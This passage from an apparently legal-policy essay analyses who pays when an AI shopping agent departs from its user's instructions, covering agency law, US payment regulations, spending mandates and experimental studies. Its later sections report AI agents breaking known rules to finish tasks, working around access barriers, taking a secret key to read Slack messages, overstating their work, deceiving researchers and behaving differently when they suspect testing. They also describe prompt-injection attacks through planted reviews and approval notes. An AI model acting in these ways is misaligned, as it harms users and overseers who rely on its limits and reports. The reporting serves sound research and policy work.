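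The law on injuries to outsiders is similar. Ana has to pay for harm caused by Ben's careless driving on an errand, even if she chose and supervised him well. The user of a tool generally has to pay only if she was careless herself. An outsider harmed by an AI agent may therefore have a weaker claim against its user than against an employer whose employee did the same thing.

### Applying agency law by analogy

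Kerr's proposal would let software bind its user only within some limit of authority, which would remove Ana's main disadvantage. A court could do something similar, without deciding that software is a person, by asking what a reasonable assistant would have understood from Ana's instruction and then what the store could reasonably believe she had allowed.

Ana could probably show that the toner order went against her instructions, but the order looked ordinary, so the store could probably show that it reasonably believed the software had her permission. If giving the software access to that account amounts to telling the store that the software may buy for her, the subscription binds her. It seems right to protect a store that had no reason to suspect a problem. If users weren't bound whenever their agents departed from instructions, they would have less reason to supervise them, and stores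 would be wary of accepting orders from those agents.

The harder part is replacing Ben's duty to repay her. Some company would have to take his place, and it is not obvious which one. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, considers five ways of assigning the roles:

- The AI agent is the user's legal agent. This fails because software can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence.
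- The provider is the user's agent, and the AI agent is its subagent. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put her interests above the provider's, and the software can do neither reliably.
- The provider is the user's agent and takes full responsibility for the software. The paper's example is an invented literary agency that uses AI to pitch novels for new authors.
- The AI agent acts for a business, and the user is an outsider dealing with it. Someone booking a flight through an airline's own AI agent is in this position, as Moffatt was.
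- There is no agency at all. This covers someone who uses ChatGPT to research flights, or who lets the coding tool Cursor update a blog under her own name.

Ana's case falls between the literary agency and the blog. The paper puts the blog outside agency because Cursor acts under its user's name. But human agents often act in the principal's name too, as when they sign documents under a power of attorney, so this doesn't seem enough to rule out agency. The provider's system chose the cartridge and the payment plan, which matters more. Lin's distinction between Workday and a spreadsheet would group Ana's provider with Workday. But Lin was interpreting statutes that expressly cover agents, and a provider could deny that it ever agreed to act for Ana or under her control.

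*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes much the same argument as the anonymous paper but puts more weight on control. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's conduct depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who wrote its hidden instructions, and the user. The user can't see or change most of this, so it is unclear who the principal is. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals".

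Divided control threatens an AI agent's loyalty to its user. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450, and buys it at the higher price because its provider has a deal with the seller. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human agent who did this secretly would breach his duty, and his principal could claim back what he had gained.

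Still, their argument is better support for the claim that providers may be poor agents than for the claim that the user isn't a principal. A law firm's client doesn't control how the firm trains its lawyers or what its partners tell them, but she is still the principal. A principal needs the power to give instructions as the work goes on, and Ana usually has it, because she can redirect her AI agent or stop it. The main difference between the firm and Ana's provider is that the firm has accepted the role of agent and has professional legal duties that it can't easily remove by contract.

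Scholars such as Lior and O'Keefe have proposed making providers liable for AI agents roughly as employers are for employees. Cheong and colleagues agree with the underlying principle that the party best placed to manage a risk should bear it, but they doubt that the legal test would work. Courts decide whether an employee has left the scope of the job by looking at factors such as drunkenness and personal motives, which don't apply to an AI agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that every deviation by the software would count as part of the job, leaving the provider fully responsible.

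Prompt injection may be the nearest thing to a frolic, because planted text makes the agent serve someone else's purposes. A provider could argue that the agent was then acting outside its job, but it would probably lose if the court followed *Bushey* and asked what was foreseeable, because providers know that AI agents read pages written by strangers.

### Solving the problem by design

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply these rules directly to software, because the threat of liability can't deter a program. They treat agency law as a list of harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority or serving two parties with conflicting interests, and ask how engineers can prevent each one.

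Part of Desai and Riedl's answer is the API, which lets one program make requests of another. A store that takes orders through an API can decide which requests to accept and what information they must contain. For example, it could require separate confirmation for recurring orders. Another part is value alignment, which means training a model to act as people would want when their instructions are incomplete. This partly serves the same purpose as implied authority. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have largely neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want the training to cover both. They also want AI agents to explain their actions, including before they act, so that users can step in.

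An explanation before payment would have saved Ana $98 if she had read it. APIs would have helped less, because her agent worked from screenshots of the store's ordinary pages and used a checkout designed for people. Training can't remove every error. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai accept that an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions may exceed its implied authority. They mention a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, and note that the right choice isn't obvious when bird flu has raised prices.

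Better design would make disputes like Ana's rarer, but it would not determine who pays when they occur. It also relies on providers to train their products to be loyal to someone other than the provider. Cheong and colleagues would impose legal duties on each company that shapes an AI agent and require records of which company influenced what the agent did. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the evidence. That shift could help Ana considerably, since her provider probably holds any record of her agent's screens.

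## Bank and card rules: who pays for a purchase the user did not want

Suppose Ana asks her bank to reverse the $98. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, explains that federal law limits consumers' losses from "unauthorized" payments and requires the bank to prove that a payment was authorized. The bank can settle her complaint without a court deciding whether the subscription contract binds her. But Congress and the regulators defined "unauthorized" long before AI agents could make purchases, and the definition fits them badly.

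### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

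There is an important exclusion. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer "furnished the access device" to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account, in the CFPB's text of the regulation. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator here.)

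Suppose Ana lends Ben her debit card to buy toner for under $60, and he spends $500. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, she is "fully liable" for what he spends beyond her permission until she notifies the bank.

If a transfer is unauthorized, her loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three steps:

- She can lose up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is lost or stolen.
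- She can lose up to $500 if she misses that deadline.
- She can lose an unlimited amount to transfers that take place more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorized one, if she still hasn't reported it. The bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that a thief has her card and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she loses $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she loses $150, because the $50 limit applies to everything he takes before her reporting deadline on Wednesday night.

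These two limits matter less for AI agents, because Ana usually still has her card. If no card was lost or stolen, a consumer owes nothing for an unauthorized transfer as long as she reports it within 60 days of the statement, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a Federal Reserve guide. In disputes over an agent's debit-card purchases, the consumer therefore tends to owe either the full amount or nothing. The CFPB does not let banks charge a customer more for carelessness, even if she wrote her PIN on the card, so she shouldn't lose the protection for choosing an unreliable agent either.

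The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that banks can also be liable for an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error. Ana could try this argument, but she would probably lose because the mistake was in the shopping, and her bank sent the store exactly what the store charged.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use as use by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", when the cardholder gets no benefit from it. State law determines whether someone had authority, so the agency rules that applied to Ben matter here too.

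This definition protects consumers less than Regulation E's because it treats purchases made with apparent authority as authorized. In a 1983 Utah case, two wives argued that their husbands' spending on their card accounts was unauthorized. The majority sided with the bank because the husbands had their own cards on the accounts and so appeared to have permission.

Regulation Z does not expressly exclude people the cardholder gave her card to, but the CFPB reaches much the same result in an official comment. A cardholder who lets a relative or coworker use her card is liable for anything they buy beyond her permission until she notifies the card issuer.

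The benefit condition can also defeat a claim. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim that the spending was unauthorized, because he had benefited. Ana's bank could similarly argue that she benefited because she received toner.

Under Regulation Z, the issuer can't charge the cardholder even the $50 for an online order that someone placed without authority using only the card number and other details printed on the card. This is because the issuer has provided no way to identify who was using the card.

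### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorized only if a "person" other than the consumer made it. For Regulation E, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. Ana would be little better off if the law treated her agent as a person.

If the agent is just Ana's tool, as UETA's drafters thought, then she made the payment herself, and it can't be unauthorized, however far the agent strayed from her instructions. The user-agent presumption is at its harshest here because it denies her the protection without considering what she wanted.

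If the provider made the payment, a person other than Ana made it, because a company counts as a person. But Ana gave the provider access to her account, so the exclusion for people she furnished with an access device applies. The same would be true if a court treated the software itself as a person. She would then have the right to cut the agent off by notifying her bank, but this might not stop the toner purchases, because the store collects the later payments itself under the subscription.

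Her best reply is that she never furnished anything. If her agent worked in her own browser and paid with a card already saved in her store account, the provider may never have seen the card number. The Consumer Bankers Association regards it as an open question whether giving credentials to an AI agent counts as furnishing an access device. But the phrase "other means of access" seems broad enough to include a logged-in account. That reading would save the association's members money, yet the association presents the possibility as a gap in consumer protection.

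### Three versions of the toner order

The outcome depends on what went wrong. Suppose the agent did one of the following:

- **It misread the instruction.** As before, it took "under $60" as a limit on each payment and signed Ana up for monthly toner. She disputes $98.
- **It ignored the limit.** It understood that she wanted to spend less than $60 in total but bought a $140 double pack anyway.
- **It obeyed planted text.** A fake product review told it to buy a $200 gift card and send the code to a stranger.

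Ana probably bears the loss from the subscription under both regulations. If the agent is her tool, she made the payment. If it isn't, she gave access to someone who did more than she authorized. If she paid by credit card, she may have a better chance with a separate procedure for billing errors, which covers goods the cardholder never accepted. She would have to refuse or return the unwanted cartridges and give written notice by the procedure's own deadline.

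The result is the same for the double pack, but it is harder to defend. Ana set a clear limit and the agent broke it, so she has a much better case that it lacked actual authority. But under Regulation E the exclusion applies even when the other person had no actual authority, and under Regulation Z the CFPB's comment covers people who exceed their permission. A bank therefore doesn't have to ask whether the agent misunderstood or disregarded her. If Ana could show that she never furnished an access device, she might have a claim under Regulation E, but the bank could still argue that she benefited from the toner unless she sent it back.

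The gift card is different because Ana received nothing and a human wrongdoer was involved. If the attacker "initiated" the debit-card payment, Ana would owe nothing as long as she reported it in time, because he is another person, he had no authority, and she never gave him access to her account. But he persuaded her agent to use the card rather than using it himself, so the bank could say that the agent initiated the payment with access she had provided.

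The official comments differ slightly on this point, which could cost Ana $200. The comment on Regulation E covers a person who "obtained the access device" through fraud or robbery, which doesn't describe the attacker well. The comment on Regulation Z fits him much better because it also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A card issuer could still argue that the agent appeared to have Ana's authority, but her claim is clearly stronger with a credit card.

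| What the agent did | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the instruction and subscribed | Ana probably bears the $98 | Ana probably bears the $98, unless the billing-error procedure helps |
| Ignored the limit and spent $140 | Ana probably bears the $140 | Ana probably bears the $140, unless the billing-error procedure helps |
| Obeyed planted text and spent $200 | Unclear: $0 if the attacker initiated the payment and she reports in time, otherwise $200 | Probably $0, and at most $50, if the payment counts as fraud; otherwise $200 |

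The major card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized transactions. For the gift card, this would remove any remaining $50 liability. It doesn't help with the subscription or the double pack, because the promise also covers only "unauthorized" transactions. The networks also let cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrive, but Ana's toner arrived as ordered.

### Signed spending mandates

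Some companies want to prevent these disputes by recording what the user allowed. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away works roughly like this:

1. The AI agent drafts a set of limits, such as the product and the maximum price.
2. The user reviews and approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. Her approval creates a signed "open mandate".
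3. The agent finds a product, and the store signs the details of the order. The agent then signs a "closed mandate" for that order.
4. The store and the company that supplies the payment credential each check the order against the limits that apply to them. Ordinary code does this too, so a persuasive piece of text can't talk it into an exception.
5. If the order breaks a limit, they refuse it. Otherwise the sale goes through, and the parties receive signed receipts.

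This would stop the $140 double pack and the $200 gift card, but a $55 gift card would pass if the mandate set a price limit without naming a product. Whether it would stop the subscription depends on how the agent wrote the limit. If Ana approved "up to $60 per payment" without noticing the last two words, the subscription would pass, and the store would have her signature.

A mandate can also make a user's position worse. The first version of AP2 described a case in which an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the user approves the final cart. Under AP2, the signed cart would be the key evidence in a dispute, and it would count against her. If the agent had bought the wrong shoes without asking her, comparing the mandate with the order would reveal the mistake and help her.

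But evidence of a mistake does not determine who pays for it. The designers left liability to each payment network, and the current version puts dispute handling outside the protocol. They wrote, though, that accountability should usually fall on a "user, merchant or issuer". The company that built the agent is not on that list, although it has the most influence over whether the agent picks blue shoes.

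### Cards issued to agents

Visa and Mastercard have been developing card credentials for AI agents. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* describes "Agentic Tokens", digital credentials that let an agent pay within set permissions and limits. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a related service that lets organizations set spending limits that software enforces. Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help stores tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots.

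A token limited to $60 would block the double pack, but a $49 monthly charge could still get through unless the limit covered total spending. Tokens may also weaken Ana's argument that she never furnished her agent with access, because she would have had a credential issued specifically for it. Her position would resemble that of the Utah wives, whose husbands had their own cards.

Since April 2026, Visa has required identity verification and a token for agent transactions, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, while Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that Visa also requires the cardholder to acknowledge responsibility, and that neither network has a dispute code for an agent's mistakes. A bank could use such an acknowledgment as evidence that the customer authorized the payment, but it couldn't use it to raise her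 liability above Regulation E's limits, because the CFPB forbids agreements that do so.

An agent might also avoid cards. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency). It is unclear whether Regulation E applies to some of these payments. If it doesn't, Ana could lose her protection because of a payment method she didn't choose.

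### American Express's promise

On 14 April 2026, American Express made the clearest commitment to move the loss away from the user. It said it would "in the future" protect customers from charges caused by a registered AI agent's error, and called this an industry first. Fortune (2026) noted that few people were using agents to buy things then, so the promise may have cost American Express little.

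The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that differ from what the customer approved. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it a record of the request she approved. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express would then pay the full price and other reasonable charges she incurred because of the error.

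This would cover the $140 double pack if Ana couldn't return it. The gift card seems to qualify too, since the terms depend on what she approved, whatever the agent's reason for departing from it. The subscription is less certain. If the record showed that she approved a single cartridge, she should get her money back, but if it showed only "toner under $60", American Express could argue that each payment complied.

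American Express may refuse claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. That is understandable, because nobody could check such claims, but people will often use AI agents for these decisions. The company can also change the terms at any time. It has not said whether it would bear the cost of a claim itself or try to recover it from the store or the agent's provider.

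The protection avoids most of the difficulties in the federal rules because American Express only has to compare the agent's order with the user's request. It doesn't have to decide whether software is a person or who initiated the payment.

### What regulators have said

American regulators have offered little guidance. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The bureau has mostly been cutting back its guidance, and CFPB (2025) reported withdrawing nearly 70 documents. Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium welcomed the delay, because an early answer could become permanent and hold back useful products. But the uncertainty mainly hurts people like Ana, who would have to dispute the bank's reading over $98.

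Britain's Treasury has consulted on agentic payments, according to Chargeflow. Under British and EU law, liability depends first on whether the payer consented. If she didn't, her bank must normally refund her unless she was grossly negligent. BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules* casts doubt on whether rules of this kind adequately cover an agent that acts unexpectedly or has been manipulated.

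The EU's second Payment Services Directive has no equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion for people the customer gave her card to, so a European Ana could more easily argue that she consented to spend $60 and not $140. Her bank could reply that by giving the agent the means to pay, she consented to whatever it paid. The bank could also argue that sharing her login details with an AI agent was grossly negligent, an argument that an American bank can't use to increase her liability.

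## Experiments on how often AI agents depart from their instructions

The user-agent presumption would be easy to defend if AI agents nearly always did what their users wanted. Researchers and AI companies published a good deal of evidence on this in 2026. They measured departures from instructions, meaning actions that the user did not ask for, had forbidden or would not have approved. (An agent that steers its user toward its provider's partners is a separate problem, since it may be working as designed.)

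The agent misread a vague instruction in one of Ana's three toner orders, broke a clear limit in another, and in the third obeyed text that a stranger had planted. These errors occur at such different rates that an overall average would mean little.

### When the instruction is vague

The instruction "Reorder toner for under $60" left the agent to guess whether Ana would accept a subscription. To test guesses like this, researchers need tasks with ambiguous instructions but a definite right answer.

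OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, includes such a test. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, sales and browsing software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, which sets out when the model should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. Users get this policy by default. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

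| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths, and switching to the newer model without the policy cut them by about as much. But Astra still got about one in 23 wrong with the policy in place. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates are probably much higher than a shopper would see. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what will happen to Ana.

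An agent more often has to guess what it is allowed to do when its work continues from one task to the next. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. Each dot received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Dots exceeded their permission in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and in 19.7% of samples with ten. These violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

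In a smaller test, OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. Dots handled 45 of 49 episodes correctly, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. In the other four, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was allowed to do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose results appear in the same system card, found that the wording of instructions greatly affected how often Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute is unsure how far the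 result applies to real work.

Few people would take instructions that don't mention the internet as permission to attack strangers on it. OpenAI describes a milder version of this habit in coding work, where models tend to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. Under agency law, however, Ben can't treat an action as permitted just because Ana forgot to forbid it.

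### When the agent breaks a limit to finish the job

The $140 double pack is a different kind of failure, because Ana's limit was clear. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break a clear rule when following it would keep them from finishing a task. It tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 97 office scenarios in seven invented organizations, for 13,968 runs in total.

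In each scenario that had a rule, the agent could finish its task only by breaking the rule. For example, it might have to pay out a grant that still lacked a signature. The people who could approve an exception were away, so an agent that followed the rule had to leave the task unfinished and report back.

The researchers varied two things. They put the rule either in the user's own instruction or in an internal document that the agent would read. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", which meant telling the agent to see the job through and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The average share of runs in which the agent broke the rule was:

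| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In the runs with persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the agent had opened the passage containing the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it.

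In one run, Google's Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign in an authorized signer's name, and the payment tool rejected the attempt. It then stopped and reported the problem. After its second reminder, it noted that the tool's exception option was for resending payments that a bank had returned, but used that option anyway. When the user's instruction stated the same rule, the model followed it through six reminders.

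Ana stated her price limit, so the rates for user-stated rules fit her case better. A store's ban on AI agents is more like a rule in a document, although Lee and colleagues tested an organization's internal rules, not an outside website's terms. If the pattern also holds for website terms, agents will break a platform's rules much more often than their users' rules. That would be a problem for users, because *Amazon v. Perplexity* left them responsible under their own agreements with the store.

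Individual models varied widely around these averages. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The researchers tested no proprietary models and used only one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents in their scenarios had nobody to ask, whereas Ana's agent could usually have sent her a message.

An earlier paper, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), tested a different kind of pressure. It gave agents a performance target on which they could do better by breaking a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Nobody told the agents to break the constraint, and no attacker was involved. According to Lee and colleagues, the benchmark has 40 scenarios and states its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives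 before a task.

OpenAI's tests suggest that this problem has shrunk in its newest models but has not disappeared. In one test, the model met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, that it was supposed to respect. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote the test after training Astra, so it could not have used the test in that training. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the outer safeguards that might have stopped some of these attempts. Astra was not more likely to look for a way around the barrier when it had more time. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and 15.0% with a budget of a year.

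In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour was more aligned than that of other developers' models, but acknowledged that the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions".

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of departures like these. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI said the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model also failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

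Gangwar adds that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. More capable models therefore do not always follow instructions better. The decision also affects how to read the other figures, since OpenAI's published rates for its current models cover only those it judged good enough to release.

### How planted text takes over an agent

The gift card order involved prompt injection. An AI model receives its user's instruction and the contents of a web page as one stream of input, and it can't reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. In the text version of a page, each button and link has a number. The model replies with something like "click 1582", and the agent's software clicks that element. A sentence in a product review can therefore cause a click if it gets the model to reply with a button's number.

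Websites defend against malicious code posted by strangers mainly by stripping the code out. Iqbal explains that planted instructions get past this defence because they are ordinary sentences. He calls the agent a "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a program that was allowed to write to a billing file. A person without that permission could ask the program to save output under the billing file's name, and the program would overwrite the file. The program's permission came from one party and the choice of file from another, and nothing checked whether the permission was meant to be used for that request.

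Iqbal planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages. The attacks succeeded 73.1% of the time against a conventional agent. Iqbal also built a system that shows the model one element of the page at a time, so that a review can't influence what the model does with the checkout button. This reduced the success rate to 12.8%, and the remaining attacks could only trigger a request for the user's permission. The system disrupted 3.7% of tasks, and it still depends on the user to refuse bad requests.

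*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) studied what happens when planted text asks an agent for something that looks like ordinary work. The agent was asked to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page said the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The note linked to a page on another site, where a button would give an outside program access to the user's account.

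In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. The planted note contained a web address. If the agent registered it, the attacker would receive the account's billing events.

Hossen tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agents acted on the planted note in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced it, they did nothing unauthorized in 92 runs. Hossen then told Haiku that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that it should not trust text on web pages. Haiku still approved access in 7 of 10 runs.

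These results are striking, but they come from a small set of pages. Most comparisons used 5 to 10 runs for each combination of model and scenario, and neither model is its maker's strongest. The note's wording also mattered. When Hossen made the note less direct and moved it into small print, Haiku obeyed it in 4 of 10 runs and an older OpenAI model never did.

The defence that worked moved the decision from the model to the website. Before each run, Hossen gave the website a list of exactly what the user's task had authorized, and the site rejected anything else. The agents still tried to obey the note in all 70 attack runs, and the site blocked every attempt. It also allowed all 73 approvals that users had requested.

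This works much like AP2's signed mandates and has a similar weakness. "Complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't include a web address, so the site would reject a legitimate address along with the attacker's. Ana's instruction didn't specify a store or mention subscriptions either. Such a check can protect people only if they give more detailed instructions than they usually do.

The companies' own results are much better than Hossen's. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, tried 1,810 attacks on OpenAI's models. It estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts in a given scenario would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against Sol. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on another Gray Swan benchmark. Its later system card for Claude Opus 5 describes further gains in resistance to attacks over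 Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing.

OpenAI also sent its dots 16,600 malicious emails, mixed with harmless ones, and none succeeded. The emails came in 100 batches, so if the batches are treated as independent trials, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per batch. An automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the emails, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra to resist attacks. Human testers found some weaknesses, but OpenAI says these usually required considerable preparation by the attacker, along with very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

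Hossen's agents ran on weaker models, in an open-source framework that had no security instructions by default. The dots had a confirmation policy written by OpenAI. A user might get either kind of product without knowing which. Even OpenAI, as quoted by Iqbal, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What is known about ordinary use

Nearly all of these figures come from situations that researchers built to make agents fail. AI agents have also caused damage outside tests, but no one can calculate a failure rate from those incidents without also counting the tasks that went well.

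An OpenAI simulation comes closest to measuring how often agents depart from their instructions in ordinary work. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had the models Astra and Sol redo it, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded what Astra and Sol did.

OpenAI was most concerned about behaviour at severity level 3 or above. Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, which roughly corresponds to a serious departure from instructions. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service without permission and used it to read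 Slack messages.

Smaller problems were far more common. The monitor flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, often for behavior such as overstating how well the work had gone. An unwanted toner subscription might also be rated level 1 or 2, since the sums are small and Ana can cancel.

In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects to judging a model's alignment by counting flags on everyday tasks. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether a model would behave well in rare and dangerous situations. It matters less for the user-agent presumption, which is mostly about everyday tasks.

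The bigger problem is that the results come from OpenAI's engineers giving Codex programming work, not from shoppers. OpenAI says the results are not a direct measure of safety for outside users. The monitor can also miss things or raise false alarms.

Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and 0.76% of the original conversations. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage, saw it in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI found that Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding detection when told to.

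Contrived tasks therefore raise the measured rates, while agents' suspicion that they are being tested may lower them, and nobody knows the net effect. OpenAI now monitors outside use of Astra for misaligned behaviour, so it could eventually publish a rate based on real customers' use.

### A year of errands

Even a low rate of departure from instructions adds up over many tasks. If Ana gives her agent ten tasks a week, or 520 a year, the expected number of departures in a year is 520 times the rate per task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − (1 − rate)^520.

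At Astra's rate of serious flags, she should expect about 0.33 serious departures a year (520 × 0.00063), or roughly one every three years. The chance of at least one in any given year is 28%.

Most errands aren't as tricky as the tasks in OpenAI's workplace tests. If one errand in 20 is, Ana has 26 tricky tasks a year, and at Astra's 3.0% rate she should expect 26 × 0.03, or 0.78, departures.

| Assumption | Expected departures in a year | Chance of at least one |
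|---|---|---|
| Astra's serious flags (0.063% of tasks) | 0.33 | 28% |
| Sol's serious flags (0.135% of tasks) | 0.70 | 50% |
| Astra's 3.0%, on one task in 20 | 0.78 | 54% |
| Astra's 3.0%, on every task | 15.6 | Almost 100% |

The one-in-20 share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. No study here measures how often ordinary errands contain an ambiguity or obstacle of the kind OpenAI tested.

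Departures may not be independent either. Her agent might, for example, read "under $60" as a limit on each payment every time she uses those words. With repeated mistakes like this, some users would have several departures and most would have none, though the expected number would stay the same.

Prompt injection doesn't fit this calculation, because how often it happens depends on attackers. An agent that never reads planted text loses nothing to injection, but if an attack works, criminals will plant it wherever agents are likely to read it.

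At Astra's rate, a provider with a million users like Ana would see about 326,000 serious departures a year. Ana has little reason to prepare for something that might happen to her once in three years, but her provider can be nearly certain that it will happen to thousands of customers every week. The provider can therefore budget for these losses or insure against them far more easily than she can.

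### Whether the rate matters to the presumption

A low rate of departure from instructions supports presuming, by default, that an agent's actions are its user's own. If 999 orders in 1,000 are what the user wanted, a store that treats every order as the user's own will almost always be right, and making each customer prove that she meant her order would be wasteful.

Agents' error rate can be much higher among disputed orders than among all orders. Suppose agents place a million orders and get 1,000 wrong. Of the users affected, 800 complain, and so do 200 people whose agents did exactly what they asked. Then 80% of the complaints are justified, even though the agents got 99.9% of the orders right. A bank or court that cites the 99.9% figure when rejecting a complaint would be making a statistical mistake.

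A high rate of departures might not defeat the presumption either. Courts don't measure employees' accuracy before holding employers to what those employees do. Even if Ben got one order in ten wrong, his apparent authority could still bind Ana. That seems fair partly because employers choose their employees and can dismiss the careless ones.

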